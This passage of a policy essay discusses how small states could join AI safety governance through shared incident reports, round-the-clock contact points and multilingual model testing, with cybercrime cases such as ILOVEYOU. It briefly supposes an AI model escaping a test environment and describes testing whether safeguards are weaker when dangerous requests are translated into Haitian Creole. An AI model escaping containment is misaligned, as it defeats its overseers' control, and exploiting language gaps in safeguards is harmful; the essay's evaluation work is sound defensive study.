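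The simplest remedy would have been a phone call on day 20 to a contact point in B that could order the firm to keep the logs. The later delays would then have inconvenienced D without endangering the evidence. An up-to-date list of contacts would have saved 14 days. A standard form in both languages, with a box for the matching offence in B's law, could have saved another 24. That would leave 63 days, most of them spent waiting for the judge and the software licence, and a form would not shorten those waits.

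B also has little reason to hurry, because its own citizens lost nothing and its seven officers have local victims to help. Under the Hanoi Convention, as under older treaties, the country that receives a request normally pays the ordinary cost of carrying it out. A poor country with cheap servers could therefore pay to investigate frauds against pensioners in rich countries.

### What a shared protocol would need

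At the Geneva meeting, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session on safety, argued that countries have enough AI principles but lack "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to a United Nations transcript. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. A shared protocol would probably include a common incident report, a network of contact points and agreed test methods, each of which would have to work for a country with a handful of officials.

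| Part of the protocol | What a small state would need | Who could help |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A short form, and a right to receive reports on models its people use | Regulators in large markets |
| Contact points | Someone who answers at any hour and can get data preserved | A regional office or Interpol bureau |
| Test methods | Test questions in local languages, people to judge the answers, and access to the model | Universities and foreign safety institutes |

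An incident report form with 60 questions would suit the European Commission but be too much for a ministry with one technical officer. Ten questions might be enough, covering which model was involved, what happened, who was harmed, whether the danger continues and whom to call. The ministry would benefit more from receiving reports than from sending them. If a model used in its hospitals escaped a test environment in California, the developer might have to tell only American and European officials. A protocol could require the first regulator to hear of an incident to send a summary to every member.

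**Contact points.** A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays. That is more than half of a unit with fewer than ten officers. Interpol has suggested a 24-hour contact network for Africa and a regional hub with liaison officers from each country. Caribbean countries could do the same through CARICOM's crime and security agency in Trinidad. The regional desk would take calls at night, but only an official of the country concerned could order a local firm to keep its data, so each government would still need someone with that legal power on call.

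**Test methods.** A small state can test whether a model is less safe in its language without building a laboratory. For example, testers could translate 200 dangerous requests from English into Haitian Creole and compare the model's answers in both languages. A model that refuses 98% of the requests in English but only 85% in Creole would give four harmful answers in English and 30 in Creole. The testers would need an ordinary account with the developer, native speakers to judge the answers, and a secure way to store them. Kenya helped with a similar exercise in 2025, when safety institutes and other government testers tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

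The test result would be more useful if other countries trusted it. Haiti could not easily force a developer to repair the weakness, but a larger regulator might ask for it to be repaired if it accepted the test. Guterres said in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, according to the United Nations.

Since 2001 the World Health Organization has assessed medicines for countries that cannot do it themselves, and many national regulators rely on its findings instead of repeating the work. A similar service for AI would spare small states from running the hardest tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. It would have to work much faster, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a medicine keeps the same formula for years. Countries would also still need some testers of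 their own, since a global test in English could miss failures in Creole.

### Is inclusion only symbolic?

After the Geneva meeting, researchers, campaigners, companies and officials discussed what it would take to move "beyond symbolic participation", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Critics who call this participation symbolic have a good case, because developing countries can attend in large numbers and chair the meeting without a developer in San Francisco having to change anything. Aneja and Gupta think participation means little without the will to hold powerful companies and governments to account. They propose permanent regional forums with their own budgets, and practical tools for governments, such as standards for buying AI.

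Crime should be rich countries' main reason to include developing countries in making shared rules. In May 2000, a computer worm spread by emails titled "ILOVEYOU" infected millions of computers worldwide. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila. Prosecutors dropped the charges in August because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The Philippine Congress had passed one in June, but it could not apply to something he did in May. The victims' countries had laws and well-equipped police, but they could not extradite him because of dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries.

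AI makes such gaps more dangerous because a person with little skill can now do more harm from anywhere with an internet connection. Phone fraud shifted away from Nigeria after the country tightened identity checks, which suggests that criminals also notice which countries are weak.

But training and equipment help only where the authorities want to act. Many scam centres in Southeast Asia survive because powerful people protect them, and better forensic software would do little for police who are afraid to raid them. In 2024 the United States sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Ly Yong Phat, over the abuse of trafficked workers forced to run online scams.

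The crime argument also has little bearing on companies. Better laboratories in Accra would help Ghana catch fraudsters, but they wouldn't make an American developer test its next model. Eileen Donahoe, speaking in New Delhi, asked how countries that do not control frontier AI can still influence its safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Most of them can do so through what they buy, and a few, such as the Emirates, through what they host. A limit on training would be easy to evade if a Gulf state with enough chips stayed outside it, so the United States and China would need that state's agreement as well as each other's.

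Critics will be able to judge the Dialogue's New York meeting in May 2027 by its results. One of the Co-Chairs comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. If governments promised at the meeting to send reports of serious incidents involving an AI model to every country where people use it, officials in Saint Kitts and Nevis would learn directly of dangers they now read about in the news. The promise would not be legally binding, but the officials could at least check whether the reports arrived.
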